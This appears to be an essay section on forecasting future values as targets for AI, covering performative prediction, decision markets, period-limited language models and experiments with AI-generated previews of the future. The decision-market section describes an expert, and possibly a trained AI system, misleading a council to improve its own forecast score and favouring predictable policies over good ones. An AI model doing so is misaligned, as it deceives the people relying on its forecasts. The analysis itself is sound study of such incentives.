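Even a perfect forecast of attitudes in 2100 would only predict what people will value. But Ghenis proposes treating such a forecast first as an estimate of what people would value after reflection, and then as a target for AI. Unlike Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal starts from what people will actually come to value.

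| Claim | Example from the town | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Most residents in 2075 will put quiet before trade. | A good record on similar forecasts and, eventually, a survey in 2075 |
| Endorsement | They would still do so after learning the facts and hearing the other side. | Evidence about how people's views change when they reflect |
| Justification | AI should help to make the town quiet. | A moral argument about whose values should count, and how much |

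Endorsing values because we predict people will hold them assumes that later values are more reflective. But attitudes also change because of propaganda, fashion, fear, or the deaths of people who held the old view. If later views were always more considered, then Americans who became less accepting of same-sex relations after 2022 must have done so through reflection. Someone who calls that change a temporary backlash may well be right, but they are using a present-day judgement to decide which changes count as reflection. The reasoning is circular again if that judgement shapes the simulation and the result is then treated as a discovery about the future.

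The chapter concedes that choosing what counts as reflection involves assumptions, and asks researchers to state them openly. It also proposes that AI should aim at a distribution of values and act cautiously where those values conflict. This would protect minorities better than a single target would, but the distribution would still come from a forecast of what people will think, with no evidence about what they would think after reflecting.

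Researchers could test a small part of the step to endorsement. They could bring together a random group of residents for several weekends of evidence and argument, and have a model predict beforehand how the group's views will change. A good record would show that the model can predict the effects of that kind of reflection, but not the effects of a century of reflection in a society without scarcity, which the chapter's method is meant to project.

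Even if people endorse a value, concluding that it is justified requires a moral premise, which no survey can supply. The town's future residents might sincerely endorse quiet after years of debate, but today's baker still has to live on what she earns. If the council thinks future residents' wishes should outweigh hers, it has to argue for that. A prediction that people will support something doesn't justify it on its own either. If a German in 1928 had correctly foreseen what many of his neighbours would support in 1938, that would have given him no reason to support it himself.

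### Testing models on the past

Since we can't compare a simulated person of 2075 with a real one, we can test simulations of people from the past instead. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting alone gets leading models to write convincingly as people of an earlier period. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably remove its later knowledge. A model's training data can include many books from 1913 but nothing from 2075, so if it can't write convincingly as someone from 1913, there is little reason to trust its portrait of someone from 2075.

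Period-limited models avoid some of this problem because researchers train them from scratch on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on English text from before 1913. They built a set of 2,344 historical events to test what the model knows and whether it stays within its period. Talkie, trained on text from before 1931, has 13 billion parameters. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which reviews such models and adds Polish ones, the Ranke-4B family includes models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

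With these models, researchers could properly test the circularity objection. They could ask a model whose training data ends in 1913 what people will think about divorce, hanging or women in politics in 1963, and compare its answers with polls from that year. The inequality would limit this model just as it limits a simulation of 2075, but the researchers could see how much the old texts revealed about later attitudes. The questions would have to cover some attitudes that barely changed, or a model that predicted liberal reform everywhere would score well. Researchers should also compare the model with forecasts that people actually made in 1913.

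*Introducing talkie* describes a similar test of skills instead of values, in which period-limited models were given a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked to write new programs. They did far worse than models trained on the web, though their performance improved with size. This suggests that a model can go a little beyond its training text, at least when it is given examples, but there are no examples of opinions from 2075 to give it.

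Modern ideas can still get into a model trained on old texts. The makers of Talkie used two modern Claude models to help train it for conversation, and the blogger Simon Willison points out that such help could introduce later knowledge. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the answers in their conversational training to words from the historical sources. Old texts also over-represent people who could publish, so a model might miss a change already under way among factory workers or servants, few of whom wrote books.

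In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used historical text to study moral change over a much longer period. They produced two models for each century from the 13th to the 21st and summarised each model's answers to moral questions as 19 numbers. In one task, an AI system learned from the simulated people of each century in turn, and scored higher the closer its values came to those of later centuries.

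Qiu and colleagues tried two standard training methods. With one, the system scored best, at 31.7, when it was simply retrained on each century's current values, with no attempt at prediction. Systems that extrapolated the trend scored 31.3 at most. With the other method, extrapolation raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5. They call these results exploratory.

Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, so their models are not limited to text from their periods. They also report that the models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, so a high score may show little about real moral change. The scoring also treats whatever people valued later as progress, so a system that correctly anticipated a moral decline would score well too.

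### When previews become data

Previews could also make the simulations more circular over time. People who see a simulated future may move towards its values, then answer surveys and write posts that become the data for the next simulation. Unlike an ordinary forecast that changes the event it predicts, the preview would then change the evidence for later previews.

Suppose 60% of the town puts trade before quiet. Simulations often exaggerate the majority view, so suppose also that each preview shows a majority 10 points larger than the real one, and that public opinion then moves a tenth of the way towards the preview. The majority grows by 1 point each round and reaches 70% after ten rounds, though nobody has learned anything new about the future. Meanwhile, each survey has seemed to confirm that opinion was heading where the previews showed.

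*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies a related danger in ordinary conversations with chatbots. It defines lock-in as a population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs because of feedback loops. In its mathematical model, lock-in has two causes, the feedback loop and people's excessive trust in what they hear. In its simulations, diversity of belief starts to fall before lock-in is complete, which might give a society some warning.

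The paper also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that the range of concepts narrowed when new model versions appeared. As the paper acknowledges, this only partly supports the hypothesis. A new version may attract different users or tasks, and people can discuss fewer concepts without changing their beliefs. The council could reduce the risk by surveying some residents before they see any preview and using only those answers to build the next one.

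### Future Design

In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have developed Future Design, a method in which living citizens play the part of future generations. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues had groups choose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for later groups. When one member was assigned to represent the later groups, 60% of groups chose to leave more, compared with 28% of groups without a representative.

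Keishiro Hara, Saijo and colleagues reported in 2019 on a trial in the town of Yahaba. Some groups of residents planned for 2060 as themselves, and others imagined they were living in 2060. The two kinds of groups set different priorities, and when they negotiated a joint plan, more than half of the agreed measures came from those who had imagined living in 2060.

The data-processing inequality applies to these citizens too, since they know no more about 2060 than their neighbours do. Future Design seems to work by changing how much weight people give to the future. In the laboratory, changing that weight was enough because everyone knew that later groups would want more money. The residents of Yahaba had to guess what people in 2060 would want, so the trial shows that role-playing changed the plan, but it doesn't show that people in 2060 will prefer the result. Participants may also have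 favoured the future partly because they thought the organisers expected it.

For the car-free town, the method has an advantage over simulating a woman from 2075. The baker who spends an evening arguing as a shopkeeper of that year has to work out for herself why such a person might want the street closed or open. She also knows which parts she made up, and her neighbours can question her about them. An AI system could supply forecasts of the town's population or climate, which she could use or reject as she decided what her successor would care about.

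## What happens when a forecast changes the choice it describes?

Once the council publishes a forecast, residents can react to it. If the forecast is that many drivers will switch to buses, some may switch because they expect a better service, while others may keep driving because they expect emptier roads. A forecast is called performative when publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. Performative forecasts can still come true, but several different forecasts may each come true if published, so the council cannot choose between them on accuracy alone.

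### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes a healthy bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which makes it insolvent. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warns that afterwards "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along.

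Merton's main example was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Many of those workers, unemployed after the First World War and barred from union jobs, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton pointed out that the strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit Black workers. A forecast that the car-free street will fail could similarly help cause that failure if it led banks to stop lending to the shops.

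Merton also described the opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because people react to it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet, which leads drivers to fill it. According to the paper, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make reliable public forecasts of the economy impossible.

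### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Two 1954 papers, Herbert Simon's on elections and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow, because a forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions in advance.

Suppose that without a published forecast, drivers assume nobody else will switch to buses, and 20% of them switch. If the council forecasts publicly that a share f will switch, more drivers expect frequent buses, and the share who switch becomes 0.2 + 0.5f. A forecast of 20% would be correct if the council kept it private, but publishing it would raise the share to 30%. Publishing 30% would raise it to 35%. A published forecast comes true only if f = 0.2 + 0.5f, so the council would have to publish 40%.

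Simon's general argument can be drawn in a square. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis shows the result, both from 0% to 100%. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The line showing how people respond must start on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and end on the right edge, at or below it. If the line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast would come true if published.

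The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make the response jump. Suppose the council promises extra buses only if the forecast is below 50%. With the extra buses, 60% of drivers switch, and without them 40% do. Any forecast below 50% then leads to 60% switching, and any other forecast leads to 40%, so no forecast comes true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that correct public forecasts may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

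Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the 1954 method requires knowing how much people will believe the forecast. If drivers give it only half as much weight as the council assumed, the response is 0.2 + 0.25f. Publishing 40% would then produce 30%, and the correct forecast would be about 27%.

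### When more than one forecast would come true

Now suppose drivers care much more about what others do, because the bus company will run a good service only if most people use it. If the forecast share is f, let the share who switch be 3f² − 2f³. A forecast of 10% would lead only 2.8% to switch, while a forecast of 90% would lead 97.2% to switch.

Setting 3f² − 2f³ equal to f gives three solutions: 0, 0.5 and 1. The council could correctly forecast that nobody will switch, that half will, or that everyone will. But the 50% forecast is unstable. The table shows what happens if the council starts slightly above or below it and repeatedly publishes the latest result as its next forecast.

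| Publication | Share who switch, starting from a 45% forecast | Share who switch, starting from a 55% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Second | 38.9% | 61.1% |
| Third | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| Fourth | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| Fifth | 17.1% | 82.9% |

Small errors near 0% or 100% shrink with each publication, while small errors near 50% grow, so only forecasts of 0% and 100% are stable. Both are perfectly accurate, but one leaves the town with empty buses and the other with empty roads. A forecaster who chooses between them is choosing the town's future and needs a reason other than accuracy.

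Palacio-Vera's model suggests where to expect this. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even though no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

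### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended these ideas to machine-learning models that make a separate prediction for each person. For example, a bank that predicts that a borrower may default will charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that result from its use. They call it performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

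In a simplified version of one of their examples, when a model gives residents near a bus stop a probability p of taking the bus, the residents' actual probability is 0.6 + 0.2p.

| Model | Forecast | Residents who take the bus | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates by almost 7 points because the exaggeration persuades a few more residents to take the bus, which makes the group as a whole easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The model is optimal only in having the lowest error, and residents might reasonably prefer the unexaggerated forecast of 75%.

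A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, normally gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that this is generally no longer true once a forecast can influence the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, rules can be designed so that the best-scoring report is as close as desired to a forecast that is accurate once its own influence is counted. This is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

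Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes. The other two numbers describe the measure of error: γ is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β is how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which the model should move. For a single forecast judged by squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than 1, meaning that the result must move less than the forecast does. In the first bus example, ε is 0.5, so each new forecast halves the remaining gap to 40%. In the second, the result moves up to 1.5 times as far as the forecast, so the guarantee does not apply. The forecast of 50% is still performatively stable, because retraining on its exact result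 would reproduce it, but retraining after any small error would lead away from it.

Later research makes stability look less useful as a guide to policy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that retraining can converge on the model with the highest performative error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that forecasters who may randomise can always find accurate public forecasts efficiently, but that these forecasts can be worthless. In its example, an event is one percentage point likelier than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely when it is higher. Suppose the event is the bakery's survival. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and just over 50% will be almost perfectly calibrated, but will have a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than a coin toss. Forecasts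 of 0% and 100% would each score 0.01, because the bakery would survive 1% of the time after the first and 99% of the time after the second. These two forecasts tie for the best score but lead to opposite outcomes, and the baker probably cares which one happens.

Policies also tend to involve thresholds, like the council's rule about extra buses, and these break the condition for convergence. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even without the jumps that thresholds cause, finding a stable model can become computationally intractable if the forecast's influence is strong enough. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, avoid both problems by choosing at random among several models, and prove that some stable mixture always exists. With the council's threshold, a forecaster could toss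 a coin to decide whether to publish 49% or 50%. The results would be 60% and 40% respectively, so the average forecast would be 49.5% and the average result 50%.

That may be good enough for a social media company, which makes millions of predictions and can update its model dozens of times a year. But the council will publish one forecast, and it will be wrong by at least 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

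### When the forecaster's audience makes the decision

A forecast can also change an outcome by changing what the council does. If an AI system gives the closure an 80% chance of hurting trade and the council drops the plan, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. Forecasters are therefore more likely to discover that they were too optimistic about a closure than too pessimistic, because they can only check a forecast against trade figures if the council goes ahead and closes the street.

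A forecast's influence on the choice also gives the forecaster a reason to mislead. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, explains that only forecasts about the chosen action can be scored, so an expert may do better if the decision-maker chooses one action rather than another. Suppose the council will either close the street or make it one-way, depending on which has the higher forecast chance of increasing trade. An expert believes the chances are 60% for the closure and 10% for the one-way street.

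| | Honest expert | Misleading expert |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the closure | 60% | 5% |
| Forecast for the one-way street | 10% | 10% |
| Council's choice | Closure | One-way street |
| Expert's expected Brier score | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The misleading expert gets a much better score by steering the council towards a predictable failure, and the false forecast about the closure is never tested. Even without bad intentions, an AI system could learn to favour predictable policies over good ones if developers trained it to minimise its error on the policies that councils adopted.

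The same problem affects decision markets, Robin Hanson's term for markets in which people bet on what will happen if a particular policy goes ahead. One remedy is for the council to choose partly at random. For example, it could commit to picking the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time, then divide the expert's score by the probability it had given to the option it picked. The probabilities cancel out, so the expert's expected score is the sum of the expected scores for both forecasts. An honest expert's expected score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. A false forecast of 5% for the closure has an expected score of 0.54, which raises the total to 0.63, so lying now makes the expert's score worse.

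The random choice that keeps the expert honest also means the council will sometimes choose the worse policy, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. In the example, the chance that trade increases falls from 60% to 57.5%. Cutting the random share to 1% would reduce that loss to half a percentage point, but the expert's score would be multiplied by 100 whenever the unlikely option came up, which would make any payment based on it very erratic. The council also has to follow through on the random choice. Few councillors would want to tell residents that they had picked the worse plan by lottery, and an expert who expects them to back out has the earlier incentive to be dishonest. But random choice would also produce evidence about what policies cause, as drawing lots among towns would.

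*Proxy Forecasting* suggests instead asking experts about something the council can observe whatever it decides. The council could survey 300 shoppers about whether they would keep coming under each plan, and score experts on how well they predicted the answers. It could then simply choose the plan with the better forecast. But the method depends on how well the proxy matches what shoppers actually do, and people who say they would keep coming may not.

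The council could instead ask one expert for a recommendation and align the payment with its own interests, an approach that *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) mentions. If the expert earned £1,000 whenever trade rose, the expert's best strategy would be to recommend the closure. This stops working if the expert also owns the retail park. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops payments that can make honesty worthwhile even for experts who care which policy wins. These payments are easiest to design when the council knows how much the expert stands to gain, which the expert may not disclose.

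### Can a forecast win people over to a value?

Suppose the council publishes a forecast that by 2040 most residents will value quiet more than trade. Some residents may take this as evidence that quiet matters more than they thought. Others may not want to be on the losing side. If enough of them change their minds, the forecast will come true, but this will not show that they would have changed their minds without the forecast.

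The closest evidence comes from elections, where researchers have looked for a bandwagon effect, in which people move towards the side ahead, and an underdog effect, in which they move towards the side behind. One of the clearest tests used a change in French law. Before the change, voters in some overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the result. Rebecca Morton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points, and found that those who did vote were more likely to back the expected winner. Some of that apparent bandwagon effect could have come from the loser's supporters staying at home rather than from anyone changing sides.

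Probability forecasts may have a stronger effect than polls because they make a race look less close. If a candidate is forecast to get 52% of the vote, with a typical error of 2 points, the chance of winning is about 84%. In experiments published in 2020, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that such forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. So if a council published an 84% chance of the closure winning a referendum, people on both sides might stay home.

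Other studies have mixed results. In an experiment reported in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections* (Fleitas, 1971), poll results did not make people switch votes without a strong emotional cue. Besco (2016) found that American partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind, particularly if they often discussed their vote with others. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concern for fairness. If they are right, the same forecast could push different people in opposite directions, and a small average change could hide larger individual changes.

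Surveys can also make bandwagon effects look stronger than they are. In *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns*, Bartels analysed a survey from the 1980 American primaries and found that expecting a candidate to win increased support for that candidate, but that people also tended to expect their favourite to win. If residents who value quiet say that quiet will prevail, the council cannot tell from that alone whether the expectation shaped the value or the reverse.

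How much a forecaster can influence the result without lying depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast. Suppose support for quiet would be 48% after a forecast of 50%, and each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 1 point of support. To raise support to 50%, the council would have to publish a forecast of 70%, which would be wrong by 20 points. With an effect this weak, only one forecast comes true (about 47.8%), so an honest forecaster cannot change which side wins. If residents respond as strongly as the drivers in the second bus example, an honest forecaster can make either value win.

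None of these studies tested forecasts of values, and a vote is much easier to change than a value. However, people hear about an election for a few months, while they could hear for decades that a value is bound to prevail.

### What should the council publish?

Before publishing a forecast, the council could ask random groups of drivers what they would do if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other drivers were going to switch. Presenting these figures as hypothetical would avoid deceiving anyone, although people may react more strongly to a real forecast. The answers would give a rough response curve and show whether it is likely to cross the diagonal once or several times.

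If it crosses once, the council can publish the forecast that accounts for its own effect, and say how large that effect is. For the first bus example, it could write, "We expect 40% of drivers to switch. Without this forecast, we would have expected 20%." The second sentence shows residents how much of the change depends on their believing the first. It might also weaken that belief, so the council should include it in the version it tests.

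A range can allow for uncertainty about how much people will trust the forecast. If full trust makes 40% the correct forecast and half as much trust makes it about 27%, the council could publish "27% to 40%". If drivers respond to the middle of the range, between 28% and 37% will switch, and the forecast will be right in either case. But a range would not help in the second bus example, where it would have to run from 0% to 100%.

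In that case, the council should publish each self-consistent forecast along with the expectation that would bring it about: "Nearly everyone will switch if most drivers expect the buses to be good, but hardly anyone will if most expect them to be bad." Residents would know that the result depends on them and could debate which one they want. The council could also make the better result less dependent on a forecast by guaranteeing frequent buses for the first year, so drivers would not have to guess what everyone else will do.

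## Do vivid AI pictures of the future change public attitudes?

A council could show residents a realistic picture of their street as it might look in ten years instead of publishing a forecast. In experiments, vivid AI previews have changed people's feelings more reliably than their support for policies. Pictures of car-free streets raised support for a transport bill. Realistic pictures of climate disasters upset people but did not make them more willing to make sacrifices overall, and AI-written letters from the future had no detectable effect on support for climate policy. Nearly all of these results come from questions people answered within minutes of the preview. None of the experiments tested whether the previews made people's beliefs about the future more accurate.

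### A flood on your own street

Much of this work starts from the idea of psychological distance, the feeling that something is far away in time or space, unlikely, or a problem for other people. If people ignore climate change because it seems remote, a picture of their own street under water might make it feel closer. *Visualizing the Consequences of Climate Change Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2019) proposed a tool that would make such a picture for any address, in the hope that seeing their home or childhood street flooded would make people more willing to act.

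*ClimateGAN* (Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that followed, which uses two programs called the Masker and the Painter. The Masker estimates how far away each part of a street photograph is and what it shows, such as road, car or building. It then marks the pixels that would be under water in a flood. The Painter fills the marked area with water that reflects the sky and the houses, and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. Photographs of the same street before and during a flood are very rare, so the team built a virtual world of 1.5 square kilometres, flooded it with about a metre of water, and trained the Masker partly on pictures of it.

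Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, put the system on a public website in October 2021. Visitors could enter any address on Google Street View and see it under flood, wildfire or smog (Tousignant, *This Climate Does Not Exist*, 2021). The site suggested places they might care about, such as a childhood home. People who tried an early version said it made them sad or motivated them to act.

Such comments are weak evidence that the pictures changed anyone's attitudes. Schmidt and colleagues tested only the pictures' realism, by asking people which of two looked more like an actual flood. The pictures were also poor forecasts. The Masker works out where water would lie if a flood happened, so it could flood a house on a hill as readily as one by a river, and users could not set the depth. The more ambitious 2019 proposal was to use a climate model to decide which places to flood, and eventually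 to add "decision knobs" so that viewers could see how different choices changed the result. General-purpose image generators can now produce a flooded street from a written description, but they also lack a climate model.

### Is distance the obstacle?

The theory behind these pictures has much weaker support than its popularity suggests. In their review *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) concluded that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby. The review covered 27 opinion polls from around the world and 30 experiments, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). Some studies even found that people who thought of climate change as harming distant places were more willing to support action.

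Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026), in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action*, pooled many studies. In surveys, people who saw climate change as more distant did less about it (r = −0.24). But in 34 experiments that tried to make it feel closer, the average effect on action was only r = 0.03. People who already care about climate change may both act more and notice its effects nearby, which could explain why making it feel closer to others changes little.

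However, *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* reports a German experiment in which distance did make people less willing to take low-cost steps to protect the climate. Closeness may also change people's reasons without changing their decisions. In two experiments by Brügger, Morton and Dessai (*“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*), people who focused on distant effects relied more on their scepticism when deciding what to support, while those who focused on nearby effects relied more on fear.

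Another possibility is that most of the experiments barely reduced the distance. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used stories that reduced it much more. Its system asks people about their lives and writes the opening of a story set in a possible future. People then continue the story themselves, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, the stories were about a cyberattack on satellites. The table shows how much the stories changed people's answers, in standard deviations.

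| Effect of writing the story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with writing about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

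The stories made both problems feel closer by about the same amount, but they changed attitudes about satellites much more. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had more settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Participants who already knew something about science funding hardly changed their attitudes. The two experiments also measured attitudes with different questions, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, a vivid preview of the street closure would influence residents most when the plan was new and they had not yet heard the arguments.

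### When people suspect that a picture is artificial

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI pictures of disasters. It reports three experiments with 2,580 Americans. In the first, 534 people read a call for climate action. Some saw only the text, while others also saw either a schematic or a realistic AI picture of a flooded city. The second experiment repeated this with 552 people and pictures of invented cities struck by wildfire, hurricane or flood. Participants rated their reactions on seven-point scales.

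In both experiments, the realistic pictures raised fear, sadness, guilt and despair by about a point, more than the schematic ones did. They also made people feel that the message threatened their freedom, by 0.8 points in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. People who felt this threat tended to get angry and argue against the message (a response called reactance). They were also less willing to make personal sacrifices for the climate. Bünzli and Eppler think the two reactions offset each other. In the first experiment, average willingness was 4.2 with text alone, 4.6 with the schematic picture and 4.5 with the realistic one. Neither increase was statistically significant after adjusting for factors such as age and politics, and the second experiment found no significant overall effect.

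The third experiment, with 1,494 people, tested whether it matters where people think a picture comes from. One group read the text alone, another also saw a realistic picture, and a third saw the same picture labelled as AI-created. The researchers asked people who saw the unlabelled picture whether they thought it was a photograph.

| What people saw | Willingness to make sacrifices | Felt threat to freedom, compared with text | Trust in the sender, compared with text |
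|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 | | |
| Unlabelled picture, taken for a photograph | 4.9 | +0.33 | No significant change |
| Unlabelled picture, thought to be AI or possibly AI | 4.3 | +0.68 | −0.62 |
| Picture labelled as AI-made | 4.6 | +0.60 | −0.60 |

The picture upset people about equally whether or not they thought it was real. But those who suspected it was AI-generated were significantly less willing to make sacrifices than those who read only the text. The labelled group's lower score could be due to chance.

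The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so we can't conclude that it lowered willingness by half a point. Someone who dislikes climate campaigns may be quicker to call a picture fake, and may have been less willing to make sacrifices in the first place. But this cannot explain the whole result. If the picture had no effect, everyone who saw it without a label should average about 4.8, like the text-only group, regardless of where they thought it came from. Only 148 people took it for a photograph, so if the three groups were roughly equal in size, the actual average was about 4.5. The unlabelled picture therefore probably reduced willingness in this experiment, but we can't tell how much of the reduction came from suspicion.

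By the same estimate, the label made little difference to willingness, which was 4.6 with it and about 4.5 without. Trust in the sender fell about as much with the label as it did among people who suspected AI for themselves, so labelling did not protect the sender's reputation. But a campaign would gain little by hiding the picture's origin, because about seven in ten people who saw it unlabelled suspected AI or were unsure.

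These proportions may already be out of date. The pictures had dramatic lighting and other stylised features, and Bünzli and Eppler acknowledge that they may not look fully photorealistic by current standards. Better pictures might arouse less suspicion. But as people get used to convincing fakes, they may start to doubt genuine photographs. The researchers suggest testing labels that certify genuine photographs as real.

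### Letters from 2050

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under two accounts of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. A control group read the accounts as a factual report, a second group read them as AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050, and a third read them as AI-written letters from their own child. The third group's letters ought to have made 2050 feel closest, because they used the child's name, age, gender and location.

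Parents who read the letters felt more empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. But their support for a package of climate policies was almost the same as the control group's, differing by −0.01 and −0.05 points on a seven-point scale. Given the size of the experiment, a true increase of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who gave was 3 or 4 percentage points higher among those who read the letters, which is well within the range of chance, and the child's letters did no better than the stranger's.

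In an analysis they had not planned, Powdthavee and colleagues found that the letters made the good future seem better and the bad one worse. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Parents may have found a letter from a happy 2050 too good to be true. Seeing the good future as less likely could have cancelled out the effect of greater empathy, since people who thought it was likely tended to support the policies more.

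The results cover only the 1,654 parents who opened and read both accounts, out of 2,422 who passed the earlier checks. The researchers had announced this rule beforehand, but it removed far more people from the letter groups, leaving 659 parents in the control group, 515 with the stranger's letters and 480 with the child's. If the groups started out equal in size, about 82% of the control group read both accounts, compared with 64% and 59% of the letter groups. The parents who finished the letters may have been unusually patient or interested in the climate, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable. Many parents also did not read the letters, a practical weakness that the results do not reflect.

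### From feelings to judgements

A psychological experiment without AI helps explain why strong feelings may have so little effect. In *A causal link between mental imagery and affect-laden perception of climate change*, Karlsson, Asutay and Västfjäll (2023) asked 1,000 Americans to consider four dangers, including floods and wildfires. The researchers told one group to picture each danger as vividly as possible. A second group solved puzzles that involved mentally rotating shapes, which makes it hard to picture anything else. A third received no instructions. Before and after, all three groups rated their mood and the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 100.

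| Group | Change in mood | Change in perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pictured the dangers vividly | −26.6 | +4.8 |
| No instructions | −19.3 | +2.7 |
| Solved puzzles that blocked mental pictures | −8.7 | +1.4 |

Picturing the dangers therefore affects how people judge them, but the effect on mood was several times larger. By the end, the groups did not differ significantly in how much risk they saw or in whether they intended to do things like hang out their washing instead of using a dryer. The puzzles may also have worked partly by distracting people from the subject.

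Pictures in the news show a similar gap. Rutgers' *Analyzing Impact of Climate Flooding Images and Political Cues in News Coverage* describes an experiment in which 4,408 American adults read an article with a photograph of a flooded house, a map of flood risk, or no picture. The photograph made flooding seem slightly more threatening, but it did not change how people saw climate change as a whole or directly increase their intentions to take political action. The map did not change how threatening flooding seemed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to inform the public, because the map was meant to show how common floods are, which a photograph of one flooded house cannot do.

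### Showing what a policy would do

Dubey and colleagues found a clearer effect on policy support in their experiments on car-free streets. Across two studies, 3,129 Americans considered a hypothetical bill that would spend $500 billion on public transport and walking, and halve dependence on cars. Walsh, in *Sustainable policies get a boost from AI-generated visuals*, reports that average support on a scale from 1 to 10 was 5.4 among people who read a sentence about the bill's results, 6.0 among those who saw a cartoonlike drawing, and 6.4 among those who saw a realistic AI picture. Republicans who saw the AI picture were about twice as willing to sign a petition as Republicans in the other groups.

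Compared with text, the AI picture raised support by one point and the drawing raised it by 0.6 points. In the first disaster experiment, too, a schematic picture did at least as well as a realistic one. If the council has an artist who can sketch the closed street, a photorealistic version may add only a little support.

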